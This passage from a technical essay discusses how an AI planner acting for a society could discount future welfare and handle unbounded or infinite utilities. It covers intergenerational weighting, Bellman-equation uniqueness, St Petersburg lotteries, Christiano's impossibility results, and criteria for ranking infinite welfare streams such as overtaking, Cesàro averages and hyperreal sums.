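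Millner and Heal defend the shift with the example of Ada and Bertha, 60-year-old twins who inherit a fortune. A planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends hers quickly, while Bertha saves. If the planner came back ten years later and again gave the sisters equal weight, it would want to take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. A planner that kept to the original settlement would leave the savings alone.

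Here the shift seems fair, because Ada has already had her share of the benefit. The shift is harder to defend across generations. If one group of families discounts at 0.1% and another at 1.5%, and children inherit these attitudes, the patient group counts four times as much as the impatient group after a century and about 1,000 times as much after five centuries. An impatient person born in 2500 would have almost no weight because of when somebody switched the AI on. Millner and Heal consider time invariance more plausible as a description of choices between generations.

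Pitis also objects to letting the first generation decide for all later ones, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. After each step, the planner mixes the shifted weights, in proportion η, with fresh ones, in proportion 1 − η. The original plan binds forever if η = 1, and the planner starts afresh at every step if η = 0. If the AI uses Alice's factor for the group and sets η to 0.9, it still renovates the hotel after two years. At η = 0.5, Alice's weight never rises above 1.5 times Bob's, and the AI always prefers investing next year to investing now.

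In a version of the work-and-play example, the agent's tastes change over ten days, and it begins to value an occasional day of play. With η = 1, the agent ignores the change, playing once and then working forever. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105 instead of 3.200, so the freedom to adapt lowers the plan's value by only 3%.

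### Counting the preferences of later generations

*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) keeps a single constant discount factor and weakens the unanimity condition instead. In its model, each person lives for one period, cares about later periods too, and has a child who has the same tastes and discounts the same way. The planner must give every person in every generation positive weight, but has to agree with a unanimous preference only if all later generations share it.

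These conditions put a lower bound on the planner's factor. Suppose people's tastes differ enough that no one's utility function is a weighted sum of the others'. Let wᵢ be the planner's weight on person i today and vᵢ its weight on that person's child. Today's person values the next period at γᵢ, and the child values it in full. For the planner to give each family's tastes the same share in both periods, its factor γ has to satisfy

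$$\gamma\,w_i=\gamma_i\,w_i+v_i.$$

Since vᵢ is positive, γ must be higher than γᵢ for every i, so the planner has to be more patient than the most patient citizen. If everyone has the same utility function and the number of periods is finite, γ only has to exceed the least patient person's discount factor. Feng and Ke regard this as a special case, because even slight differences in taste raise the bound to the most patient person's factor. With infinitely many periods, that higher bound applies even when tastes are identical.

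They conclude that a pure time preference close to zero, such as Stern's, is justifiable. The argument is useful because it starts from the preferences of impatient people and doesn't assume that impatience is wrong. But one very patient citizen can set the minimum patience for a planner who acts for everybody, and the result doesn't determine how much more patient the planner should be.

For Alice and Bob, the bound is 2/3. Any common factor above 4/7 favours renovating the hotel at once, which has the lowest joint total when each owner's own discount factor is used. The AI might also approve a project that both owners would reject. If a project costs each of them 1 now and returns 1.2 next year, that return is worth only 0.8 to Alice and 0.4 to Bob today, but an AI with a factor of 0.9 values it at 1.08 and goes ahead. Feng and Ke's condition permits this because next year's people benefit.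 In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model, next year's people are still Alice and Bob, so this argument works only if their later selves have separate claims on the planner.

For a joint project with a fixed set of owners and a clear starting date, the best approach is to add up the individually discounted payoffs once, at the start, and let the owners' relative weights shift from then on. The AI then carries out the plan the owners agreed on. A government has no natural starting date, and its citizens keep changing. A single discount factor at least as high as that of the most patient citizens is easier to defend there, and it lets the AI choose from the current state alone. It will sometimes override a preference that everyone alive shares, but such preferences come from impatience, which is a weak reason to burden people who are not yet born.

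## When the sum or its expected value is infinite

An AI can rank policies by expected discounted welfare only if the expectations are finite. The limits that Berdoz and Wattenhofer place on utilities ensure this, because they also limit state welfare. If state welfare never exceeds U_max in size, then for every trajectory

$$\left|\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tW(s_{t+1})\right|\le\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,|W(s_{t+1})|\le U_{max}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t=\frac{U_{max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

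An average of such sums has the same bound, so the expected value is finite too.

The bound also gives the standard planning equation a single solution. For the best policy, the equation is

$$V(s)=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,W(s')+\gamma V(s')\,\middle|\,s,a\,\right].$$

Suppose two bounded functions V₁ and V₂ both satisfy the equation, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. In a given state, take the action that is best according to V₁. It may not be best according to V₂, so V₂ is at least the value its equation gives for that action. When we subtract, the welfare terms cancel, and V₁ exceeds V₂ by at most γ times their average gap in the next state, which is at most γD. The same holds with V₁ and V₂ exchanged. So D is at most γD, and since γ is less than 1, D must be 0.

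*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses this argument to prove that a planner can start from any guess and approach the solution by applying the equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to reduce it to a hundredth of its original size. The survey also proves that no policy, even one that randomises or remembers the whole past, does better than the solution.

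The argument fails if D can be infinite. Suppose γ is 0.9, welfare is always 6, and the state records the date t. The true value is then 60, but the function 60 + 0.9⁻ᵗ also satisfies the equation, because its extra term grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each step, which cancels the discounting. That term doesn't correspond to welfare at any date, and only the requirement that V be bounded excludes this solution.

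### Growth

If welfare starts at 1 and grows at a rate of g per step, the discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(1+g)^t=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1+g)}\qquad\text{if }\gamma(1+g)<1,$$

and infinite otherwise. With 2% growth, γ must be below 1/1.02, or about 0.980. The yearly factors of both Stern and Nordhaus are above this limit. Just below it, the total is finite but very sensitive to γ: it is 94 at γ = 0.97, 182 at 0.975 and 2,500 at 0.98.

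Welfare will not grow by 2% a year forever, and any model in which growth eventually stops has a finite total. But that total may depend heavily on when growth stops. Suppose γ is 0.99 and welfare starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year until it levels off. If it levels off after 500 years, the total is about 26,000. If it levels off after 1,000 years, the total is about 3.5 million, of which the first century contributes 169. An AI using this model would accept almost any loss in the first century for a slightly better chance of a longer period of growth.

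A growing economy does not have to mean that welfare grows at the same rate. Suppose everyone consumes the same amount c, and W is one of four functions of c. (In the discount-rate formula r = ρ + θg, these correspond to θ = 0, 1/2, 1 and 2.)

| Welfare | The sum converges if c grows by 2% per step | The sum converges if c shrinks by 2% per step |
|---|---|---|
| c | for γ below 0.980 | for every γ, even 1 |
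| √c | for γ below 0.990 | for every γ, even 1 |
| log c | for every γ below 1 | for every γ below 1 |
| −1/c | for every γ, even 1 | for γ below 0.980 |

With logarithmic utility, 2% growth adds only about 0.02 to welfare at each step, so the discounted total is finite for any γ below 1. Starting from c = 1, the total at γ = 0.99 is 196. In the last row, welfare cannot exceed 0 but has no lower limit, so decline causes the same problem as growth does in the first row.

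Population growth matters if W is a total instead of an average. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model the population is constant, so totals and averages give the same ranking. But if average utility stays constant and positive while the population grows by 1% a year, total welfare also grows by 1%, and γ must be below 0.990 for the sum to be finite. If average utility grows by 2% as well, the limit falls to 0.971. Making utility logarithmic in consumption slows the growth of each person's welfare but not of the population, so the limit returns to 0.990.

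### No lower bound

The logarithm creates another difficulty because it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If W is the average logarithm of everyone's consumption, one person who consumes nothing for one step makes the sum −∞, however well everyone else lives. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of this has the same expected value, −∞, as a policy with a one-in-two chance.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes a similar case, in which AI programs design their successors. Even if almost all programs eventually have nearly the same fitness, a small chance of a single catastrophic program can drive expected utility to −∞. But expected utility converges if the average utility of programs with a given fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness.

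Expected reward can be finite even when rewards have no lower bound, as long as the worst cases are rare enough. The natural logarithm of a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has no lower bound, but its average is −1. *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below* (2019) rewrites the planning equation to turn problems of this type into bounded ones. The method works for many common economic models, but not all.

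### Planning with unbounded rewards

Planning remains possible if rewards do not grow too fast relative to the discount factor. Economists express this with a weight function κ(s), a positive number that serves as a yardstick for rewards in state s, such as the size of the economy. The method requires three conditions:

- No reward in state s is larger in size than Mκ(s), for some fixed M.
- Whatever the action, the expected weight of the next state is at most λκ(s), for some fixed λ.
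- γλ is below 1.

After t steps, the expected weight is at most λᵗκ(s). The value of state s is therefore at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tM\lambda^t\kappa(s)=\frac{M\,\kappa(s)}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

Dividing all values by κ makes them bounded, and the uniqueness argument works as before with γλ in place of γ. It excludes the false solution 60 + 0.9⁻ᵗ, because any κ large enough to keep that solution bounded would have to grow by a factor of 1/0.9 per step, making γλ equal to 1. The argument also covers logarithmic utility. If consumption c is at least 1 and grows by 2% per step, κ = 20 + log c grows by less than 0.1% per step, so γλ stays below 1 when γ = 0.999. Replacing 20 with a larger constant allows γ to be even closer to 1.

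Toda (2023), in *Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions*, objects that the second condition limits growth in the best of times, which is unrealistic for an economy that alternates between expansions and recessions. His own condition limits average growth instead. Suppose output grows by 5% in an expansion and shrinks by 3% in a recession, with each equally likely to come next. With output as the yardstick, the older condition requires γ to be below 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Toda's uses the average growth of 1%, so it only requires γ to be below 1/1.01, or about 0.990. He shows that for a standard model of saving, the average condition is sufficient and almost necessary.

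Unbounded random shocks are harder to handle. *Existence and Uniqueness of Solutions to the Stochastic Bellman Equation* (2019) obtains a unique solution for some of these cases by changing how it measures the gap between two value functions. It takes the largest gap over the quantities that the planner controls and the average over the random ones.

### Finite futures with an infinite average

A policy can have an infinite expected value even if every future it may lead to has a finite sum. Imagine a reform that, with probability 1/2ⁿ, raises welfare to 2ⁿ forever, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The outcome is welfare 2 with probability 1/2, welfare 4 with probability 1/4, welfare 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible future has the finite total 2ⁿ/(1−γ), but the average is

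$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\cdot\frac{2^n}{1-\gamma}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,(1+1+1+\dots)=\infty.$$

Expected welfare can be infinite at the first step, as in a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. In that case, discounting later steps does not make the expected total finite.

In a second example, expected welfare is finite at every step, but the expected discounted sum is infinite. Welfare starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but one rise and one fall together multiply welfare by 0.9, so in a typical future it shrinks by about 5% per step. With γ = 0.97, the discounted welfare of a typical future shrinks by about 8% per step, and almost every trajectory has a finite sum. Yet the expected discounted welfare at step t is (0.97 × 1.05)ᵗ, or 1.0185ᵗ, which grows without limit,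 so the expected sum is infinite.

After 100 steps, average welfare is about 131, but the median is about 0.005, and only about 1% of trajectories are above the average. The expected sum is infinite only because of increasingly rare runs of good luck. Lowering the discount factor helps here, since the expected sum is finite for any γ below 0.952.

The same thing can happen when the only reason to discount is the risk of extinction. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year and the population grows by 1% a year for as long as society survives. Society is certain to end at some point, so the number of people who ever live is finite in every possible future. But the expected population in year t is proportional to (0.999 × 1.01)ᵗ, which grows by about 0.9% a year, so the expected total is infinite.

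### Ties and missing optima

Suppose the AI can choose among three options: the reform in the first example, a version of it that doubles welfare in every outcome, and a coin toss between the original reform and welfare of 0 forever. The doubled version is clearly better than the original, and the coin toss is clearly worse. All three have an expected value of +∞, so the criterion ranks them equal. Ord notes that such ties violate the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better in every case.

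The same ties arise in ordinary decisions. If a routine tax change has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the first example's lottery, its expected value is infinite too. If every action has an infinite expected value, every agent counts as aligned under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, including one that acts at random. If the actions also have small chances of leading to a matching lottery over ever worse futures, their expected values become ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, and no agent counts as aligned.

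Growth can also leave the AI with no best policy, even if every plan has a finite value. Suppose a fund grows by 5% a year, welfare is proportional to the amount spent, and γ is 0.97. Each year of waiting raises the present value of spending the fund by 1.85%, so waiting another year is always better, but waiting forever yields nothing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a similar example of an idealised agent that should take a certain action eventually, but always does better by taking it one step later. The paper guarantees a best policy by requiring utility to be continuous, which roughly means that very late events can change the value of a history only slightly. Discounted sums of bounded welfare meet this condition.

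*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that a very open-minded AI cannot avoid assigning probabilities like those in the St Petersburg gamble. The agent in the paper gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, though it may give lower probabilities to more complicated programs. Its utility depends on what it will perceive. If a computer could find streams of perceptions with utility above any given level, then every policy has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined.

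The proof compares how fast the agent's probabilities shrink with how fast utilities can grow. The probabilities for successive programs shrink no faster than some computable function. But the largest number that any of the first n programs can output exceeds any given computable function of n infinitely often. No general method can find this largest number, because not every program halts. De Blanc uses these numbers to construct environments whose utilities are at least as large. For infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1, so the expected value cannot converge to a finite number.

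*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves the sharper result, in a related setting, that a computable utility function has finite expectations if and only if it is bounded. In his 2009 paper, de Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could consider fewer environments, use an uncomputable utility function, or care about something other than its perceptions. He considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest solution.

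Berdoz and Wattenhofer's agent uses both a bounded utility scale and a specific world model instead of all computable ones. Using a specific model would not be enough without the bounded scale, because the expected value is already infinite under a single model that includes the coin-toss economy.

### Comparing options without giving each a value

The three reforms tie because the criterion gives each option a number and then compares the numbers. Some theories compare the options directly instead. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory averages the difference between two options across the possible states of the world. If a new version of the reform adds 1 point of welfare in every period, whatever the state of the world, its advantage is 1/(1−γ), even though both options have infinite expectations. Kenny Easwaran has proposed cutting off extreme outcomes on both sides,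 calculating the average and then moving the cut-offs outwards.

These methods give only a partial ranking. If two reforms offer the same St Petersburg lottery but depend on separate coins, their average difference is undefined, because either can exceed the other by an unlimited amount. Adding 1 point to every outcome of one reform leaves the difference undefined. An AI that used these methods would need another rule for options they cannot rank.

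Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the difficulty lies in the preferences themselves. In their example, Lin values money in proportion to its amount, without limit. She holds a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble, and a stranger offers to exchange it for a ticket to an identical gamble with a different coin, plus $100. The trip to make the exchange costs $50, so she sets out. On arrival she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. She refuses the exchange and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had won, because her own is worth more to her than any finite amount. An AI with such preferences might pay for a study of a reform and then reject the reform whatever the study found.

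Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. According to this principle, an option that is at least as good as another given each of a list of possible findings is at least as good overall, even if the list is infinite. Economists usually accept the principle for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs point out that the standard arguments for it, such as that it is foolish to pay to avoid information, do not depend on the length of the list.

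They prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy the principle's counterpart for lotteries exactly when a sequence of bounded numbers can represent them, with each number after the first used only to break ties in the earlier ones. For example, an AI could first maximise the probability that humanity survives, and compare bounded welfare only between policies with equal probabilities. This avoids Lin's mistake, but then any increase in the chance of survival, even one in a trillion, outranks every possible gain in welfare. Strangely, the theory also allows today's happiness to have absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's and so on forever, but does not allow each day's happiness to have absolute priority over the previous day's.

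### An impossibility proof

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities*, derives a contradiction from even weaker assumptions, without requiring preferences to be complete or transitive, or a utility function to exist. We can follow his proof with futures whose total welfare is 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. Each is more than twice as good as the last, so a fair coin toss between 0 and 3 is better than 1 for certain, a toss between 0 and 9 is better than 3 for certain, and so on.

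Consider a lottery L that gives 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. We can also describe L as a lottery over coin tosses:

| Probability | Coin toss | Which is better than |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0 or 3 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0 or 9 | 3 |
| 1/16 | 0 or 27 | 9 |
| … | … | … |

Replacing each toss with the certain outcome in the last column makes every part of the lottery worse and so, by a dominance principle, the whole lottery worse. But the new lottery gives 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, which is L again, so L would have to be better than itself.

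If there is also no limit to how bad things can get, a contradiction follows from the weaker principle that a lottery is better than the status quo if all its parts are better, and worse if all its parts are worse. Suppose the outcomes are +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. They contribute +1/2, −3/4, +9/8, −27/16 and so on to the average. If we group the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every group has a negative average, so the lottery must be worse than 0. If we leave the first on its own and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, every group has a positive average, so the lottery must also be better than 0.

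Hyperreal values do not resolve these contradictions, which concern the preferences and not the numbers that describe them. Christiano considers several other responses:

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Treat all infinitely good options as incomparable | Adding a benefit in every possible case may not count as an improvement |
| Ignore very small probabilities | Combining several options can push some outcomes below the threshold and reverse a preference |
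| Stop representing uncertainty with probabilities | Requires a different theory of decisions, which nobody has yet worked out |
| Give up unbounded utilities | Requires people who care without limit to change what they value |

He considers the last response by far the easiest, and the third the most appealing for someone committed to unbounded utilities.

Several replies to his post suggest keeping unbounded utilities but allowing only probabilities that shrink fast enough. If the reform led to welfare 2ⁿ with probability 2/3ⁿ instead of 1/2ⁿ, its expected welfare would be 4 per step. But an AI would then have to consider a future less likely because it would be very good, regardless of the evidence. An infinite mixture of permitted lotteries can also violate the rule. The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* instead modifies the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived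 probability and utility, so that they allow unbounded utilities.

### Whether to put a bound on welfare

Bounding W is usually the practical choice for a government AI. Russell and Isaacs think most of the common arguments for doing so are weak. Some rely on the intuition that nobody should pay a great deal for a tiny chance of a huge reward, which is suspect because people judge large numbers badly. In one experiment, people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000. Other arguments appeal to convenience, which is no evidence about what we should value. The better argument is that unbounded preferences lead to mistakes like Lin's.

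Russell and Isaacs report an objection by the philosopher Vann McGee to putting an upper bound on the value of a life. With such a bound, there must be some future date from which a thousand years of perfect happiness would be worth less to us than a chocolate bar today, which seems absurd. Discounted sums of bounded welfare have the same consequence, because a change that starts late enough can't outweigh even a small gain today. Anyone who finds McGee's objection convincing therefore has to reject the discounting as well as the bound.

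A bound can also distort decisions that involve no infinities, which is Ord's main complaint about it. Let T be the number of people alive, all equally well off, and let W be T/(T + 10 billion), which never exceeds 1. Saving one life then adds about 30 times as much to W in a population of 10 billion as in one of 100 billion, although the person saved gains just as much. Average utility on a fixed scale has a different problem, because if the top of the scale is 10, the AI cannot distinguish a society that people would rate 10 from one that is far better.

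Raising the bound allows such differences but restores the influence of tiny probabilities. Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* defines fanaticism as the view that, for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is even better. A finite bound rules this out, but a high one permits something close to it. Suppose the choice is between welfare 6 forever and a gamble that gives the highest possible welfare forever if it succeeds and 0 forever if it fails. The gamble's success probability must be above 60% for it to be worth taking if the highest welfare is 10, but only above 6 in a trillion if the highest welfare is a trillion.

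Capping welfare gives the St Petersburg reform a finite expected value, but the reform can still be attractive. If welfare cannot exceed 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, the reform's expected welfare is 41 at every step. An AI that maximised expected discounted welfare would choose it over a steady welfare of 40, even though there is a 97% chance that the reform would leave welfare at 32 or less.

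## Ranking infinite futures without discounting

The undiscounted welfare sum cannot distinguish a steady future from one that is twice as good at every step, because both totals are infinite. Economists have proposed several rules for comparing such futures without discounting. These rules compare welfare streams, which list the welfare numbers along a trajectory, such as (1, 1, 1, …).

Two conditions are central to this literature. Strong Pareto requires that one welfare stream rank above another if it is at least as good in every period and better in at least one. Finite anonymity requires that swapping welfare levels among finitely many periods not change a stream's rank. The undiscounted sum satisfies finite anonymity but violates strong Pareto.

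We can test each rule on the same five streams: (1, 1, 1, …), (2, 2, 2, …), (0, 1, 1, …), (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …). We call the last two the odd stream and the even stream, after the steps at which welfare is 1.

### Comparing running totals

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed the overtaking criterion in 1965. It compares the totals up to a date T and then moves T forward. In the version that Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, use, stream u is at least as good as stream v if, from some date T₀ on, its running total never falls below v's:

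$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-v_t)\ge 0\quad\text{for all }T\ge T_0.$$

One stream of welfare, u, is at least as good as another, v, if from some date on u's running total is never below v's. If the reverse is not also true, u is better. After T steps, (2, 2, 2, …) leads (1, 1, 1, …) by T points, and (1, 1, 1, …) leads (0, 1, 1, …) by 1 point, so the rule ranks both pairs as strong Pareto requires. It also ranks the odd stream (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above the even stream (0, 1, 0, 1, …), because the odd stream's lead alternates between 1 and 0 and is never negative. Ord uses a stricter version, which does not rank these two streams because it requires the lead to stay above zero from some date on.

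David Gale's catching-up criterion of 1967 also tolerates a deficit that shrinks to zero. It requires only that

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(u_t-v_t)\ge 0,$$

where the lim inf is the lowest level that the lead keeps approaching in the long run. The two criteria disagree about (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) and the same stream one step later, (0, 1/2, 1/4, …). The first is always ahead, by 1/2ᵀ after T steps, so it wins by overtaking. By catching up they tie, which seems right because both have a total of 1.

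Both criteria leave some simple pairs of streams unranked. If we raise the first step of the even stream from 0 to 1/2, the odd stream's lead alternates between 1/2 and −1/2, so neither stream stays ahead.

Planners can use these criteria without summing welfare over an infinite future. Cai and Nitta's *Treating the Future Equally* solves a standard model of economic growth without discounting for a finite number of periods, then lets that number grow. Under two conditions, the limit of these solutions is a plan at least as good as any other feasible plan, according to a version of the overtaking criterion.

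### The long-run average

Another rule ranks streams by their average welfare in the long run, which mathematicians call the Cesàro average:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t.$$

The averages of the five streams are 1, 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The rule ranks (2, 2, 2, …) above (1, 1, 1, …), but it treats (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …) as equal, which violates strong Pareto.

Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, derives this rule from axioms and defends it. Strong Pareto and finite anonymity conflict with completeness and continuity, as explained below, and Nakamura prefers to weaken strong Pareto. The weaker axiom applies only if one stream is better at every time by at least some fixed amount. For example, the stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) is better than (0, 0, 0, …) at every step, but its advantage shrinks towards zero, so the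 weaker axiom does not apply. Both streams have an average of 0.

The average is also unaffected by anything that lasts for a finite time. An AI that used only this rule could let society suffer for a thousand years, as long as society later recovered completely. Since that period includes the whole lives of everyone now alive, the rule seems unsuitable for a government unless another rule breaks its ties.

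Some bounded welfare streams have no long-run average. Suppose welfare is 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four and 0 for eight, with each run twice as long as the last. The running average is 1/3 after 3, 15 and 63 steps, but 0.71, 0.68 and 0.67 after 7, 31 and 127 steps. It keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3.

Nakamura extends the rule to all bounded streams with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that suitable extensions exist but does not single one out. Different extensions can give this stream any value from 1/3 to 2/3. We could instead use the lowest level that the average keeps approaching, here 1/3. But if we exchange the 0s and 1s, the new stream also scores 1/3, so the two scores add up to 2/3 even though the streams add up to a welfare of 1 at every step.

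### Letting the discount factor approach 1

Jonsson and Voorneveld start from the discounted sum and let γ approach 1. In their rule, limit-discounted utilitarianism, u is at least as good as v if

$$\liminf_{\gamma\to1}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}(u_t-v_t)\ge 0.$$

The rule subtracts the streams before taking the limit, because the separate totals would both go to infinity. For the odd and even streams, the discounted difference is

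$$1-\gamma+\gamma^2-\gamma^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

The odd stream's discounted total is higher by 0.526 at γ = 0.9 and by 0.503 at γ = 0.99, and the difference approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. The odd stream is therefore better by half a point. If we multiplied the discounted totals by 1 − γ before taking the limit, we would get the long-run average wherever it exists, as Georg Frobenius proved in 1880. That scaling would shrink the difference to zero.

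The even stream is the odd stream postponed by one step, with a 0 in front. Under Jonsson and Voorneveld's compensation principle, postponing a stream by one step makes it neither better nor worse if the new first step has the stream's average welfare. The odd stream's average is 1/2, so the even stream, which starts with 0 instead, is half a point worse than the odd stream.

The average is the right compensation for repeating streams if we accept two other conditions. The first, Koopmans's stationarity axiom, is that adding the same first step to two streams does not change how they rank. The second is that, when two streams differ at only finitely many steps, the one with the larger total over those steps is better. Suppose that adding a step of welfare c to the front of the odd stream, (1, 0, 1, 0, …), produces a stream that is exactly as good. By stationarity, adding a second such step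 also makes it no better or worse, so (c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) is exactly as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, …). These streams differ only in their first two steps, which total 2c and 1, so c must be 1/2, the odd stream's average.

Some economists have argued that an impartial rule should treat the odd and even streams as equally good, but this conflicts with either stationarity or strong Pareto. If the two streams were equally good, stationarity would keep them equally good after a 0 was added to the front of each, so (0, 1, 0, 1, …) would be as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). The first of these is the even stream, so the odd stream would also be as good as (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …). Strong Pareto rules this out because the odd stream is better at the first step and equal at every other.

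The limit rule can rank every pair that overtaking or catching up can rank, but it turns some strict preferences into ties. One example is a stream with welfare 1 at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 elsewhere. Catching up ranks this stream above the same stream postponed by one step, while the limit rule ranks them equal because the stream's average is 0, so postponing it loses nothing.

Jonsson and Voorneveld prove that three conditions determine how the rule ranks two streams whenever the difference between them has a finite sum or eventually repeats. The conditions are strong Pareto, the compensation principle and additivity (adding the same stream to both streams does not change their ranking).

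Outside this class, some pairs remain unranked. Suppose welfare is 0 from step k! to just before step 2 × k!, for every whole number k, and 1 at all other steps, where k! = 1 × 2 × … × k. The rule does not rank this stream against the same stream postponed by one step, with welfare 0.9 in the added first step. If the added step had welfare 0, the loss from postponing would keep moving between 3/4 and 1 as γ approaches 1, so 0.9 offsets the loss at some values of γ but not at others.

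### Hyperreal sums

The rules so far compare streams without giving each one a total. Ord gives each stream a total by replacing the real numbers with the hyperreal numbers. The construction has four steps:

1. Write down the stream's running totals. For (1, 1, 1, …) they are 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. Treat the whole list as a single number, and add or multiply lists position by position. The list 1, 2, 3, … is the infinite number ω. The ordinary number 5 is the list 5, 5, 5, ….
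3. Count two lists as the same number if they agree at a "large" set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. For every set of positions, either that set or the set of all remaining positions is large, but not both. Any set that contains a large set is also large, and so is the overlap of two large sets.
4. Count one number as greater than another if its entries are greater at a large set of positions.

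The stream (2, 2, 2, …) has running totals 2, 4, 6, …, so its value is 2ω. The stream (0, 1, 1, …) has running totals 0, 1, 2, …, so its value is ω − 1. Adding c points of welfare at one step raises a stream's value by c, and adding c points at every step raises it by cω. Swapping finitely many steps changes only finitely many running totals, so it leaves the value unchanged. Ord's sums therefore satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

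The odd stream's running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and the even stream's are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. The odd stream is ahead by 1 at the odd positions, and the two are equal at the even positions. The odd stream is therefore better by 1 point if the odd positions form a large set, and the streams tie if the even positions do. The rules in step 3 allow either set to be the large one.

Mathematicians call a complete choice of large sets a free ultrafilter. They prove that free ultrafilters exist using the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many arbitrary selections at once, but no finite description can specify one. Ord therefore treats a claim as settled only if it holds for every ultrafilter. By this standard, the odd stream is at least as good as the even stream, but whether it is better is indeterminate. He also suggests averaging over ultrafilters, although he does not know how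 to define such an average. If the odd positions formed a large set under half of them, the odd stream would be ahead by 1/2, as under the limit rule.

The table shows how each rule ranks the first stream in each pair against the second. The last row gives the discounted sum for comparison.

| Rule | (2, 2, 2, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) | (1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 1, 1, …) | Odd and even streams |
|---|---|---|---|
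| Undiscounted sum | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Overtaking or catching up | Better | Better | Better |
| Strict overtaking | Better | Better | Not ranked |
| Long-run average | Better | Tie | Tie |
| Limit of discounted differences | Better, without limit | Better by 1 | Better by 1/2 |
| Hyperreal sum | Better by ω | Better by 1 | Better by 1 or tie |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | Better by 10 | Better by 1 | Better by 0.53 |

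All the rules except the undiscounted sum also place the first three streams above the odd and even streams.

If we accept only rankings that hold for every ultrafilter, hyperreal sums rank streams exactly as strict overtaking does. Ord recommends strict overtaking, the simpler criterion, to anyone who only wants a ranking. Hyperreal sums also measure how much better one stream is than another. For example, a stream with welfare 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 at all other steps, has an average of 0, but its hyperreal value is √ω rounded down, which is infinite but still far below ω.

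The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a civilisation with a finite supply of energy could live forever by hibernating for longer and longer periods. If it is active for one year at a time and each hibernation lasts twice as long as the last, it is active for about 30 of the first billion years. Ord puts the value of such a future at roughly log ω, which is small for an infinite value.

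Hyperreal values still depend on timing in one respect. Postponing (1, 2, 3, …) by one step and putting a 0 in front lowers its value by ω. Ord argues that strong Pareto requires the new stream, (0, 1, 2, 3, …), to be worse, because it is also the original stream with 1 point taken away at every step.

None of the undiscounted rules that separate these streams limits how much a society may have to sacrifice. Suppose one society has welfare 1 forever, while another has welfare 0 for a million steps and 1.001 from then on. The second needs another billion steps to make up its loss, but the running totals, the average, the limit rule and the hyperreal sum all rank it higher. A discounted sum ranks it higher only if γ is above about 0.999999999.

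### Prospects with an infinite expected value

Ord applies the same method to uncertain prospects. In the first step of the St Petersburg reform from the previous section, welfare is 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Ord goes through the welfare levels 1, 2, 3, 4, … in order and adds each level multiplied by its probability. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, because only the levels 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute, and each contributes 1. The resulting expected value, L, is log₂ ω rounded down.

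This breaks the tie between the three options that all had an expected value of +∞. The coin toss between the reform and nothing is worth L/2, the reform is worth L, and the version that doubles every outcome is worth 2L − 2.

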